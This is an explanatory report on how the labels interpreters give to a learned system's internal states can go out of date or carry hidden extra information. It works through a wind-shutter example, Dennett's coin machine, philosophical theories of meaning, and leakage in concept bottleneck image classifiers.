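# Reading a learned system whose internal code no longer matches its labels

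## Labels, codes and the difference between a mistake and a new code

Interpretability research studies what happens inside learned systems, mostly artificial neural networks, though neuroscientists ask similar questions about brains. Much of the work is identifying what a given internal state represents. For example, a pattern of activity in an image classifier might represent wheels, or a group of cells in a monkey's brain might respond to leftward motion. Researchers record these findings as labels and rely on them, sometimes long after the system has changed.

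Training or retraining (or, in a brain, ordinary biological change) may alter what a system's internal states correspond to while their labels stay the same. If the parts of the system that use those states have changed to match, the system still works and only the labels are out of date. Anyone who reads the states by the old labels will nonetheless think the system is making mistakes, perhaps every time.

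In this report, a *code* is the regular correspondence between a system's internal states and what they stand for. A *label* is the name a designer or outside observer gives a state. The *intended scheme* is the code the designer had in mind when building or labelling the system.

### What a network's internal state is

An artificial neural network turns its input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers and computes further lists from it, layer by layer. Each number in a layer is an *activation*. In the simplest kind of network, the computer calculates each activation by multiplying the previous layer's numbers by stored weights, adding the products and passing the sum through a simple function. The list of activations at a layer is the network's internal state at that layer. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker,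 Lange and colleagues (2026) also use "internal state" for brains, where the list holds the activity of many nerve cells. They chose the phrase because it leaves open whether a measured state stands for anything.

*Training* sets the weights. In the most common form, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference. *Fine-tuning* is further training after the main training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Both adjust the weights to improve the output. Unless the designer adds a separate penalty for internal states that depart from some scheme, nothing in the procedure ties the seventeenth activation in a layer to any particular meaning. If two units in a layer swapped places, each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, the network would produce the same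 outputs, but a list of labels by position would be wrong in two places.

Any layer divides the network into a *producer*, the part that sets the internal state, and a *reader*, the later part that uses it. The *interpreter* is a person or tool outside the system that tries to say what the states stand for. The reader and the interpreter may use the same numbers for different purposes. Brain scanners, for instance, detect blood-oxygen levels, which scientists treat as a sign of nerve activity. Baker and colleagues point out that this use doesn't assume the oxygen signal stands for anything within the brain. A state can inform an interpreter even if the system doesn't use it, and a reader can make good use of a state that no interpreter has yet understood.

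### How labels get attached, and what they do

Engineers assign some labels when they design a system, by reserving a variable or unit for a quantity and naming it after that quantity. Other labels come from training on examples that people have tagged. For instance, people tag pictures with "wing" or "beak", and the training program adjusts one unit to match each tag. Interpreters assign the rest by examining the finished system.

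*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for finding and altering internal states, describes several ways to take this last route. In one, a researcher collects inputs related to a concept, records the activations they cause, and uses those to calculate a direction named after the concept. Another method scores the model's outputs for the concept and searches for an internal adjustment that raises the score. In a third, an algorithm picks out recurring features in the activations without being given a concept, and people name the features afterward. In the first two methods, the researcher chooses the name before finding anything, so whatever a search for "honesty" finds will be called honesty.

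A common tool for after-the-fact labelling is the *probe*, a simple, separate classifier that reads one property from a network's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes how a researcher records a trained model's activations on a batch of inputs, then trains the probe to predict the property (whether a noun is plural, for example) from those activations. If the probe does well, researchers usually conclude that the model has learned information relevant to the property. However, the score also depends on the probe and the examples used to train it. A probe is one kind of *decoder*, the general term for any rule an interpreter uses to turn internal states into statements about what they stand for.

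A label has no effect on what the system does, wherever the label came from. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, gave the classic warning about this for hand-written programs. He mocked his fellow AI researchers for using what he called wishful mnemonics. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, summarizes these as names that describe what the programmer would like the program to do instead of what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's complaint that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding.

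The remedy works because the computer carries out the same instructions whether the loop is called UNDERSTAND or G0034. The loop achieves just as much under the new name, so the program never deserved any credit it loses with the old one. McDermott's famous example was the General Problem Solver, an early AI program. According to a quotation in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he thought it should have been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which would have caused much less excitement. Mitchell adds that such names do affect people, because they mislead the public and can, without anyone noticing, shape how experts think about their own systems.

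McDermott worried about names that had never fitted. A stale label is a slightly different problem, because it may have fitted well when someone attached it, with good evidence. The same remedy still applies, which is to replace the names of the states with numbers and find out what each one correlates with.

### An example with four states

Suppose a device protects a house from the wind, which blows from the north, east, south or west, each a quarter of the time. Its producer takes a signal from a roof sensor and sets one of four internal states, which the designer has labelled N, E, S and W. Its reader takes the state and closes the shutters on one side of the house.

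Information theory gives a measure of how much the state reveals about the wind. One bit is what a person learns from a yes-or-no question when both replies are equally likely. Four equally likely directions take two such questions, so knowing the wind exactly is worth 2 bits. The *mutual information* between wind and state is the part of those 2 bits that an observer gains by seeing the state. It equals the overall uncertainty about the state, minus the uncertainty that is left once the wind is known:

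I(wind; state) = H(state) − H(state | wind)

where H, the entropy, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible states, each with its probability p.

Suppose the producer becomes faulty, setting the correctly labelled state 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. Label accuracy, the share of occasions on which the state's label matches the wind, is then 70%. All four states still occur equally often, so H(state) is 2 bits. When the wind is known, the remaining scatter is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits. Subtracting this from 2 bits leaves about 0.64 bits, so the state carries less than a third of the information it could, even though its label is right 70% of the time. Under any code this device is using, three states in ten are errors.

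A different producer always sets the next state along, so a north wind gives the state labelled E, an east wind gives S, a south wind gives W and a west wind gives N. Its label accuracy is 0%, but the wind fully determines the state, so H(state | wind) is zero and the state carries the full 2 bits. Anyone who knows about the shift can count back one place and get the wind right every time. A producer that picks its states at random scores 25% on the labels, even though its states carry no information about the wind.

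So label accuracy is a poor guide to information, even at intermediate values. A producer that swaps N and S but leaves E and W alone has a label accuracy of 50% and carries all 2 bits. A producer that is right half the time and otherwise picks uniformly at random among the three wrong states also has a label accuracy of 50%, but carries only about 0.21 bits.

Whether the right shutters close depends on the reader as well. If the shifted producer is connected to the original reader, the right shutters never close. When the wind blows from the north, for example, the state is E and the reader closes the east side. This is a *misreading*, in which the state carries the right information but the reader uses it wrongly. If the same producer is connected to a reader that has also shifted, so that it closes the north side on E and the east side on S, the right shutters close every time. This is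 a *changed code*, a new regular correspondence that the system's own reader uses successfully although it contradicts the labels. Both devices have the same state for each wind direction.

| Producer | Reader | Label accuracy | Information carried | Correct shutters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | As designed | 100% | 2 bits | 100% |
| Faulty | As designed | 70% | 0.64 bits | 70% |
| Always a wrong state, picked at random | As designed | 0% | 0.42 bits | 0% |
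| Shifted | As designed | 0% | 2 bits | 0% |
| Shifted | Shifted to match | 0% | 2 bits | 100% |
| As designed | Shifted | 100% | 2 bits | 0% |

Label accuracy, information carried and outward success are three separate measurements, and an interpreter who omits one will confuse devices that differ in important ways. Without outward success, the misreading and the changed code look the same. An interpreter who doesn't check label accuracy can't tell the changed code from the original design, and would keep trusting labels that are always wrong. Measuring information is the step people are most likely to skip, but it is the only way to distinguish the shifted producer from the one that picks a wrong state at random when both feed the original reader. Rewiring the reader would completely fix the problem with the shifted producer, but with the random producer even the best possible reader would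 close the correct shutters only one time in three.

### From present to used

Outward success depends on the task as well as on the states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success within a particular task. For example, the house might have movable shutters only on its north side, and the producer might always set N for a north wind and, for any other wind, pick at random between the two wrong states other than N. Three labels in four would then be wrong and the state would carry 1.25 bits, but the shutters would never fail, because their correct position depends only on whether the wind is from the north. Success on a narrow task is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a code is intact.

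The shutters' behaviour may also have nothing to do with the state. If a second wire runs straight from the roof sensor to the shutters, they will close correctly whatever the producer does, and an interpreter studying the four states could find 2 bits of information in a part that the device ignores. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish several things that the word "representation" tends to conflate: whether a state carries information, whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later parts can process, and whether those parts use it. Signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the information needed to recognise an object, but the visual system has to rework them before the object's identity is easy to extract. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that a probe by itself gives only an upper bound on the relevant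 information a language model could use.

To find out what the reader uses, an experimenter has to change the state. Neuroscientists have done this with monkeys judging which way a field of dots is moving. Altering the activity of brain area MT alters the monkey's decision, which is much stronger evidence that the monkey uses that activity than a correlation between MT and the dots. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed similar tests for language models, and *Language Models as Models of Language* describes how to carry them out. If a probe can predict a property from the model's activations, that is evidence that the activations contain information about the property. If the model does worse when the experimenter erases that information, the model was using it. And if the model does better when the experimenter pushes the activations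 towards what the probe associates with the right answer, the original state was misrepresenting the property.

The last of these tests gives opposite results for the two shifted devices if the experimenter uses a probe trained before the shift. On a north wind, the probe decodes state E as east, so the experimenter changes the state to N. With the original reader, this closes the north shutters and fixes the device. With the shifted reader, N closes the west shutters, so the change breaks a device that was working. A probe trained on the shifted states would predict the wind perfectly in both devices, so the experimenter would find nothing to correct and would miss the original reader's misreading.

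Prism glasses can put a person in the position of the shifted device, an example Baker and colleagues use more than once. The glasses flip the image entering the eye, so at first the wearer reaches left for a cup on the right. The visual system still carries as much information about the cup as it did before. Baker and colleagues call this "misuse" because the problem lies in how the information leads to a reach. If the wearer's reaching adjusted to the glasses, the same visual states would guide the hand correctly, and the misreading would have become a changed code without any further change in what the eyes deliver.

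When the producer and reader don't match, the measurements don't show which is at fault. An engineer could repair the house by shifting the producer back or the reader forward, and the shutters would work equally well either way. Whether state E still means east or already means north depends on what fixes the meaning of a state, and philosophers disagree about that. Baker and colleagues allow that the line between use and misuse can be indefinite and can move over time. They give the example of a brain region that may have evolved to deal with faces and objects but carries content related to text in people who can read, and they see no need to call this a malfunction.

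## A coin machine moved abroad: when a mistake becomes a new meaning

In the 1980s the American philosopher Daniel Dennett described a machine whose internal state seems to change meaning although nothing inside the machine changes. He called it a two-bitser ("two bits" is slang for 25 cents), and it is an ordinary soft-drink machine with a sensor for US quarters. In the excerpts of his essay that Rutgers University has put online, a quarter normally puts the machine into a state called Q, which in effect means "genuine US quarter received", and the machine then dispenses a drink.

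The sensor responds only to a coin's physical properties, so it makes mistakes. Some worthless metal discs, which Dennett calls objects of kind K, also put the machine into Q, and it occasionally rejects a good quarter. Engineers could build a more discriminating sensor, but while these discs are rare, it would cost more than it saved.

Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where people pay with quarter-balboas. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. People can tell the two coins apart by their designs, but a standard vending machine can't. The machine still sells drinks and enters the same state for a quarter-balboa as it did for a US quarter, but what counts as a mistake has changed.

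| Coin | Machine's response | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Enters Q | Correct | Error |
| Quarter-balboa | Enters Q | Error | Correct |
| Slug of kind K | Enters Q | Error | Error |
| US quarter | Rejects it | Error | Correct |
| Quarter-balboa | Rejects it | Correct | Error |

(The official exchange rate made a quarter-balboa worth exactly 25 cents, so a real owner might not have minded the odd US quarter. Dennett's example needs an owner who does.)

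The machine has the same sensor, with the same tolerances, connected to the same release mechanism, before and after the journey. In the wind example, the label went out of date because someone had altered the producer. Here the producer and the reader are both unchanged, and only the coins people put in and what the owner wants to collect are different. Dennett adds a counter that stands at 1,435,792 after ten years' service and that nobody resets for the flight. He asks whether the machine correctly detects the first quarter-balboa in Panama or mistakes it for a US quarter out of something like habit.

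### Why Q doesn't simply mean "quarter or balboa"

If Q means "quarter, quarter-balboa or slug of kind K", since all three produce it, then its meaning didn't change when the machine moved to Panama. But then the machine was never wrong in the United States either, even when a slug set Q, because Q stands for anything that can set it.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the list joined by "or". It threatens any theory on which a state means whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) credits the philosopher Jerry Fodor with the argument that causes alone can't settle what a state represents. A theory should allow for error because the possibility of error is part of what makes something a representation. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that a state counts as the belief that today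 is sunny only if it is false on days that aren't sunny.

Suppose that in the United States, 1,000 objects put the machine into Q: 990 quarters, nine slugs and one quarter-balboa. In Panama, the numbers of quarters and quarter-balboas are swapped. If Q means "US quarter", the machine is right 990 times in the United States and once in Panama. If Q means "quarter-balboa", those results are reversed. If Q means "US quarter, quarter-balboa or slug", the machine is right all 1,000 times in both countries, but this reading is the least useful to an owner who wants to know what is in the coin box.

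Fodor's own solution compares how a thought's causes depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain it with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule makes people think "zebra" only because zebras do, but zebras would still make people think it if nobody ever painted a mule, so the thought is about zebras.

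This works quite well for slugs, which get in only because they resemble quarters. A better sensor could reject slugs and still accept quarters, but a sensor retuned so that quarters no longer set Q would probably reject slugs too. It doesn't work for the quarter-balboa, which has the same weight, size and metal as the quarter. No adjustment to a sensor of this kind could make it accept one coin and reject the other, so neither depends on the other in the way Fodor requires.

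When Dennett raised the example with Fodor, Fodor answered that vending machines were irrelevant, because artefacts have only the meaning people give them, whereas human thoughts have meaning of their own. Dennett replied that thoughts raise the same problem. Something has to make Fodor's thought "horse" mean horse and not "horse or other animal that looks like one", and Dennett didn't think Fodor could find it without asking what the thought is for.

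### What fixes the meaning of Q

For a vending machine, the designer's intention is the obvious candidate for what determines its meaning. Fodor and John Searle both accepted this for artefacts, and Saul Kripke wrote that whether a machine malfunctions depends on what its designer meant it to do. This solves the disjunction problem, because the engineers wanted to detect quarters, not slugs. If only the designer's intentions count, a machine stamped "Model A Two-Bitser" makes an error every time it accepts a quarter-balboa, even after many years in Panama. If the present owner's intentions count too, the meaning changes when the owner decides it does.

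On this account, Q gets its meaning from somebody's thoughts, so the account can't explain what gives thoughts their meaning. It also gives odd results when a design goes wrong, as in Dennett's example of someone who sets out to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that is an excellent paperweight. And it is hard to apply to a trained network, because the designer usually had no intention about a particular activation.

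Ruth Millikan appeals to a history of selection instead of a designer. According to *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation* (Polo Camacho and Symons, 2021), she explains meaning through the biological role representations play in organisms' lives, and she bases that role on evolutionary history. A part's *proper function* is, roughly, whatever earlier parts of its kind did that explains why such parts still exist. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. A part can have a proper function and fail to perform it. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* stresses that the devices that produce such parts sometimes work under abnormal conditions, so that what they produce can't do its job.

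Millikan also held that what a state represents depends mainly on its reader, which she called the consumer. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter on theories of this type, illustrates her point with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call means the danger that the listeners' response helps them survive: a leopard, an eagle or a snake. If a nervous monkey gives the leopard call whenever the grass rustles, and most rustles are only wind, the call still means leopard, because climbing a tree helps the listeners when there is a leopard, not when there is only wind. So on Millikan's theory, a state need not represent its usual cause. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain why she couldn't rely on usual causes anyway. The same effect can have several common causes, as when a red face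 comes from sunburn, exertion or embarrassment.

On this account, slugs are errors because accepting them never gave anyone a reason to keep the machine. What Q means in Panama depends on how the machine got there. Dennett, who sided with Millikan here, supposes that the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chooses the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas. In that case, the first time it accepts a quarter-balboa is already correct, whatever the counter reads. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and Q comes to mean "quarter-balboa" once somebody notices that the machine is useful and starts using it.

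A history of selection doesn't always pick out one meaning, though. Frogs snap at flies, but also at lead pellets thrown by an experimenter. Selection kept the signal from the frog's eye because it led to food, but in the frog's normal surroundings the signal also occurred with small dark moving things, and the history alone doesn't settle which of these it means. The signal is wrong about the pellet if it means food, but right if it means a small dark moving thing, in which case the mistake happens later. Millikan's emphasis on the signal's reader favours food. Others think the imprecision is more fundamental. The philosopher Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, argued that neither information nor function yields meanings as precise as those people normally attribute to thoughts.

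A version of this problem affects the whole coin machine example. American owners kept the machine because it took in quarters, but they wanted quarters because they could spend them. If Q meant "coin the owner can spend here", it meant the same thing in both countries. Accepting a quarter-balboa would still be an error in the United States and correct in Panama, as in the table, but Q's meaning would not have changed. So whether a code's meaning has changed can depend on how abstractly the interpreter describes it.

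On the *present use* view, what a state means doesn't depend on its history. Some defenders say it depends on what the state currently occurs with, and others say it depends on what the state currently makes the rest of the system do. Darwin took a similar view of organs. He thought an organ that now serves some purpose can fairly be described as made for that purpose, even if it first arose for another. In Panama, Q occurs with quarter-balboas, so on this view it means "quarter-balboa".

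Anyone can check this by watching the machine, which is much easier than investigating its past. Looking at present use also leads to a sensible answer about Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person created by chance. Swampman has no history of selection, so on a strictly historical view his states mean nothing. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea partly accepts this consequence, granting that a new Swampman's states would not immediately have settled meanings.

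But the disjunction problem is most serious for the view that present use fixes what Q means. Slugs are part of present use, since the machine gives a drink for a slug just as it does for a coin. A defender can say that Q means its most common cause, but if slugs became more common than coins, Q would come to mean "slug", and giving a drink for one would no longer be an error, even though the owner would still lose money. To avoid this, the defender has to appeal to what makes the sale worthwhile to the owner, which is close to saying that function fixes the meaning.

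Dennett thought that these considerations usually agree, and that when they don't, there is nothing further to discover. "Quarter detector" is a better description than "detector of discs of a certain weight and width" because it explains why anyone built the device. He held that if two descriptions explain equally well, neither is the real one. His answer to the disjunction problem was to accept that some cases have no single correct meaning, while still counting it as an error when the machine accepts a slug in ordinary cases.

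Dennett then applied the same rules to people, and most of his opponents disagreed. In one example, a man called Jones is moved to a planet with "schmorses", animals that only a biologist could distinguish from horses, and sees one. Fodor and Searle were sure that Jones either mistakenly believes he sees a horse or correctly believes he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Kripke expressed the intuition behind this bluntly when he asked whether he didn't know directly what he meant by "plus". Dennett thought natural selection had designed people much as engineers design machines, and that there were no instructions to settle borderline cases like this one. The disagreement matters little for the coin machine, because both sides agree that it has no inner knowledge of what it means. The same is true of a unit in an image classifier.

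### Madagascar and the period in between

Place names can come to refer to something new in the same way, and here the historical record is better. In 1973, Gareth Evans used "Madagascar" to argue against the causal theory of names. On that theory, a name refers to whatever people first gave it to, provided that each later speaker means to use it as the previous one did. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) quotes the passage Evans relied on, which reports that Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard from sailors and gave the island a garbled name for part of the African mainland. Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did, and so did everyone who took it from him. By the causal theory, people who say "Madagascar" today should still be talking about that part of the mainland.

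They plainly aren't, which raises the question of when they stopped. Evans argued that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it, according to *Evans*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes on his paper. He tested this on a story about a young man nicknamed Turnip who leaves his town. Fifty years later, a different man settles nearby as a hermit, and the old people wrongly think Turnip has come back. They call the hermit "Turnip", and the young people copy them. After the old people die, everyone who uses the name uses it for the hermit. The name is now the hermit's if the young people learned nothing about the original Turnip. But if the old people passed on plenty of stories about the original, it isn't, and the young people would admit that if they heard the full history.

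Repetition therefore isn't enough to make a mistake correct. The young people may call the hermit "Turnip" every day for years and still be wrong, as long as what they believe about "Turnip" comes mostly from the other man. The situation is fairly similar for a state inside a learned system. If the state now goes with something new but the reader still responds in the way that suited the old thing, there is a good case that the state keeps its old meaning. That case is much weaker if retraining has rebuilt the response around the new thing.

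Even so, the matter must remain unsettled for a time, and for "Madagascar" that time was long. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, more than two hundred years after Polo. Michaelson suggests that later events can settle what an earlier use was. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on one record turned out to be the first scat singing, but only because other singers took it up. Similarly, an early use of "Madagascar" for the island could turn out to have begun a new naming practice, or it could have remained a slip. Michaelson leaves open whether this was already true at the time or was indeterminate until later. Santambrogio (2014), in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, argues that the old name never changed its bearer, and that people created a new name that happened to look the same. Dennett likewise allowed two ways of describing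 the coin machine. We can say that state Q changed its meaning, or that there is a new state, QB, in the same physical form.

The accounts differ on when Q's meaning changes and how suddenly. If the owner's intention decides the meaning, it changes as soon as the owner decides on the new use. If selection decides it, the change usually comes late, since the new use must first give someone a reason to keep the machine. If present use decides it, the date depends on how far back "present" extends. The counter shows an average of about 390 coins a day over ten years. At that rate, quarter-balboas overtake quarters just after the fifteenth day in Panama if we count only the past 30 days, but take another ten years to do so if we count the machine's whole life. Neither choice seems obviously right, which is roughly Dennett's point about the borderline.

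### Starting from scratch

An interpreter often has no record of what the designer wanted or what selection favoured. In the 1970s, philosophers studied an extreme version of this situation, called *radical interpretation*. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the project to a 1973 article by Donald Davidson and a 1974 reply by David Lewis. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and nothing else about him, and must work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Davidson allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour.

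An interpreter has to work out what a speaker believes and what his words mean at the same time. If Karl says "glim" whenever it rains, "glim" could mean that it is raining or, if Karl is always wrong about the weather, that the sun is out. Davidson chose between such interpretations by presuming that the speaker is right about most things, which is usually called the principle of charity. Lewis preferred to ask what Karl ought to believe given his evidence, which leaves room for reasonable mistakes. For example, an American who has just landed in Panama and feels a quarter-balboa in the dark ought to believe it is a quarter.

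A charitable interpreter prefers to read a system as using a new code rather than as constantly wrong. Of the 1,000 objects that put the machine into Q in Panama, 999 were accepted wrongly if Q means "US quarter", but only ten if it means "quarter-balboa", so the interpreter drops the old label. This is reasonable as well as generous, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a system were wrong almost every time, in a perfectly regular way, and still did its job. A regular code that the interpreter hasn't learned yet is far more ordinary.

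However, if we relied on charity alone, we would choose the reading "quarter, quarter-balboa or slug", which makes no acceptance wrong. Dennett noticed that anyone can make a system come out accurate by adding alternatives, but the resulting reading is useless. We have to presume that the system is mostly right about things that matter to what it does.

The presumption of charity can also excuse a real fault. A charitable interpreter who looked only at the states of the shifted wind device would credit it with a new code, even though the original reader kept closing the wrong shutters. The presumption has to cover how the reader uses a state as well as what the state correlates with.

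Interpreting the whole system at once gives some protection against the opposite mistake, which is to explain away a single false belief. Chalmers thinks that a language model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a question probably has a false belief, whereas one whose answer changes with the wording may have no settled belief. Suppose a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia. An interpreter could make this true by deciding that "Sydney" means Canberra, but the model's remarks about the harbour and the opera house would then become false, so it is more charitable to attribute one mistake to the model. This protection disappears if the two names are completely swapped, so that the model now associates with each name everything it once associated with the other.

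### From Karl to a language model

Chalmers proposes to do for AI systems what Lewis imagined doing for Karl. Researchers can come close to having every computational fact about a neural network, including its weights, activations and history, though they can't have every physical fact about a person. His goal is *thought logging*, in which a tool would list a system's goals, judgements and degrees of confidence as they occur. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move. He expects the work to take decades. Current tools mostly pick out concepts, which isn't enough, because a tool that detects only "kill" and "humans" can't distinguish a plan to kill humans from an instruction not to.

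Chalmers groups most theories of meaning around two principles. Under the *information* principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be present conditions or those during training or evolution. Under the *use* principle, a state represents what it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Probes rely on the information principle, and experiments that alter a state rely on the use principle. Chalmers thinks neither principle is likely to give a complete theory, and that combining them does better.

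A thought log that uses only the coin machine's parts and their current states would print the same line in Ohio and in Panama City. Chalmers discusses this problem as a consequence of externalism, the view that what a state means depends partly on the system's surroundings. One remedy is to give the logging tool facts about the environment as well. Another is to use descriptions that don't need those facts, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". For Q that might be "the coin people use here", which is true in both countries, but the owner couldn't tell from it which currency is in the box.

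A network's training history may supply some of what is missing, if training can give the network's parts functions as natural selection does for an animal's parts. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it can. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps the traits that help an animal reproduce, so they take a part's function to be whatever it contributed to reducing the error. Mutations are random, while a training program adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error, but they don't think this difference matters because both processes separate normal from abnormal working.

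What the process rewards matters more. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the first stage of a language model's training, on large amounts of ordinary text, rewards the model for predicting the next word, even when the text is false. This therefore favours probable wording, and favours truth only when the true wording is also probable. Later fine-tuning, by contrast, tends to penalise false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent. Coelho Mollo (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, similarly argues that models fine-tuned on human ratings have the sort of history that meaning requires.

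Goldstein and Levinstein reply that keeping track of the world may be the best way to predict words, in which case training would select for it as a means. A model continuing a physics textbook will do better with some grasp of physics. This seems right, but it raises the frog problem again. An activation that correlates with rain in the world also correlates with talk of umbrellas in the text, and as long as both help prediction equally, we can't tell from the training history which one the activation represents. Fine-tuning on ratings has a similar problem, since an answer can earn a good rating by being true or by being what the rater wanted to hear.

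*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can give a state a meaning only if an organised reader already exists to use it, so function-based theories can't explain how such an organisation first arises. This is a problem for a network at the start of training, when the later layers are as disordered as the earlier ones, but less of a problem for a retrained network, which already has a reader.

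Retraining does revive an old argument between Fodor and Fred Dretske, though. Dretske held that a state acquires its meaning while an animal is learning, and that errors become possible afterwards. Fodor asked what marks the end of learning. For an artificial network there is a fairly clear end, because the weights stop changing when training stops. But a company that fine-tunes the model a year later starts the learning again, usually with different examples and a different measure of success. A state that the new training alters and rewards for a new job is like the machine that the franchise-holder chose for Panama. Other states are unchanged by the fine-tuning but happen to suit the altered layers after them. They are closer to the machine that arrived by accident, and on Millikan's account the old label of such a state stops applying only when further training keeps the state for its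 new job.

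## Image classifiers whose named concepts carry extra information

Training can also leave a label accurate but incomplete, because the state it names carries other information too. Researchers have studied this mainly in *concept bottleneck models*, which are classifiers built so that people can follow how they reach an answer.

### Scores with names

In a concept bottleneck model, a producer g turns an image x into a short list of scores, one for each concept the designer has chosen, and a reader f computes the answer, f(g(x)), from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which introduced the design, uses knee X-rays as an example. The concepts include "bone spurs", and the answer is how severe the arthritis is. In the simplest version, each score lies between 0 and 1, and people interpret it as the probability that the concept is present.

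Designers hope these models will let people see which concepts led to an answer and correct the concept scores by hand. If the model has missed a bone spur, a radiologist can set that score to 1, and the model recalculates the severity. Researchers call this correction an *intervention*. In the 2020 paper, these models made about as many mistakes as ordinary networks, so the advantages seemed to come with little loss of accuracy.

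Both advantages depend on the "bone spurs" score carrying information only about bone spurs. When a score carries other information that helps predict the answer, researchers call this *leakage*.

### How a score comes to carry more than its name

The designer needs images that people have tagged with both the true concepts and the right answer, and can then train the two stages in any of three ways.

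- In *independent* training, the producer learns to predict the true concepts from images, and the reader separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- In *sequential* training, the producer learns first, in the same way. The reader then learns from the producer's scores instead of the true concepts.
- In *joint* training, both learn together. The program minimises the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss, where a loss is a penalty for being wrong and λ is a number the designer picks to set how much the concepts matter.

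Suppose a model has to distinguish bird species A and B, which both have striped wings. It gives every A a "striped wing" score of 0.7 and every B a score of 0.9. Anyone who counts a score above 0.5 as "striped" will be right about every bird. But the part of the model that predicts species from this score has learned to answer A below 0.8 and B above it, so the score also encodes the species.

A person looks at a picture of an A, sees clear stripes and corrects the stripe score from 0.7 to 1.0. The correction is accurate, but it makes the model classify the picture as B. If the person does this for every picture, the model classifies every A as B.

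Joint training favours this arrangement because it can greatly reduce the answer loss while adding little to the concept loss. The usual concept loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If every bird scores 0.9, that loss is 0.105 per bird. Lowering the As' scores to 0.7 raises their loss to 0.357, so the average rises by 0.126 if the two species are equally common. The reader can then use the scores to separate the species, which can bring the answer loss close to zero from 0.693, the value for guessing at random. The total loss can therefore fall for any λ below about 5.5. Scores of 0.89 and 0.91 would raise the average concept loss by less than a ten-thousandth, although the reader would need larger weights to separate them.

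Joint training adjusts both stages at once. A slight difference between A and B lets the reader improve, and once the reader uses it, the program can lower the loss further by having the producer widen that difference. The concept loss doesn't prevent this as long as the scores stay fairly high.

Sequential training removes the pressure on the producer, which is not trained on the answers. Even so, species A's stripes may get lower scores than B's because they are fainter, and the reader can learn to use the difference. With independent training, the scores might still be 0.7 and 0.9, but the reader is trained only on the true values, which are 1 for both species, so it can't learn to split them at 0.8.

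### The first demonstrations

Two papers from 2021 showed that leakage happens in practice. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that doctors use to grade arthritis. They trained models with only one concept each, expecting the grades to become much less accurate, and compared each model with a reader given that concept's true value. The table gives the typical error in the grade (root mean square error, lower is better) for the tenth concept and for all ten together.

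| How the model learned | Tenth concept only | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequentially | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independently | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Reader given the true concepts | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model was almost as accurate with one concept as with ten. Its error was between 0.44 and 0.50 whichever concept it used, while predicting from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. A concept's score can't predict better than its true value unless the score also carries other information. In the other two kinds of model, the errors stayed fairly close to those from the true concept, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to get what designers wanted.

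They also computed saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a score, for models trained on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even in an independently trained model. This is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, saliency methods may not suit these models. The answer loss also isn't needed to explain the result, because every picture of a species in their version of CUB has the same concept tags. A producer can therefore get the wing pattern right by recognising the species from any part of the bird.

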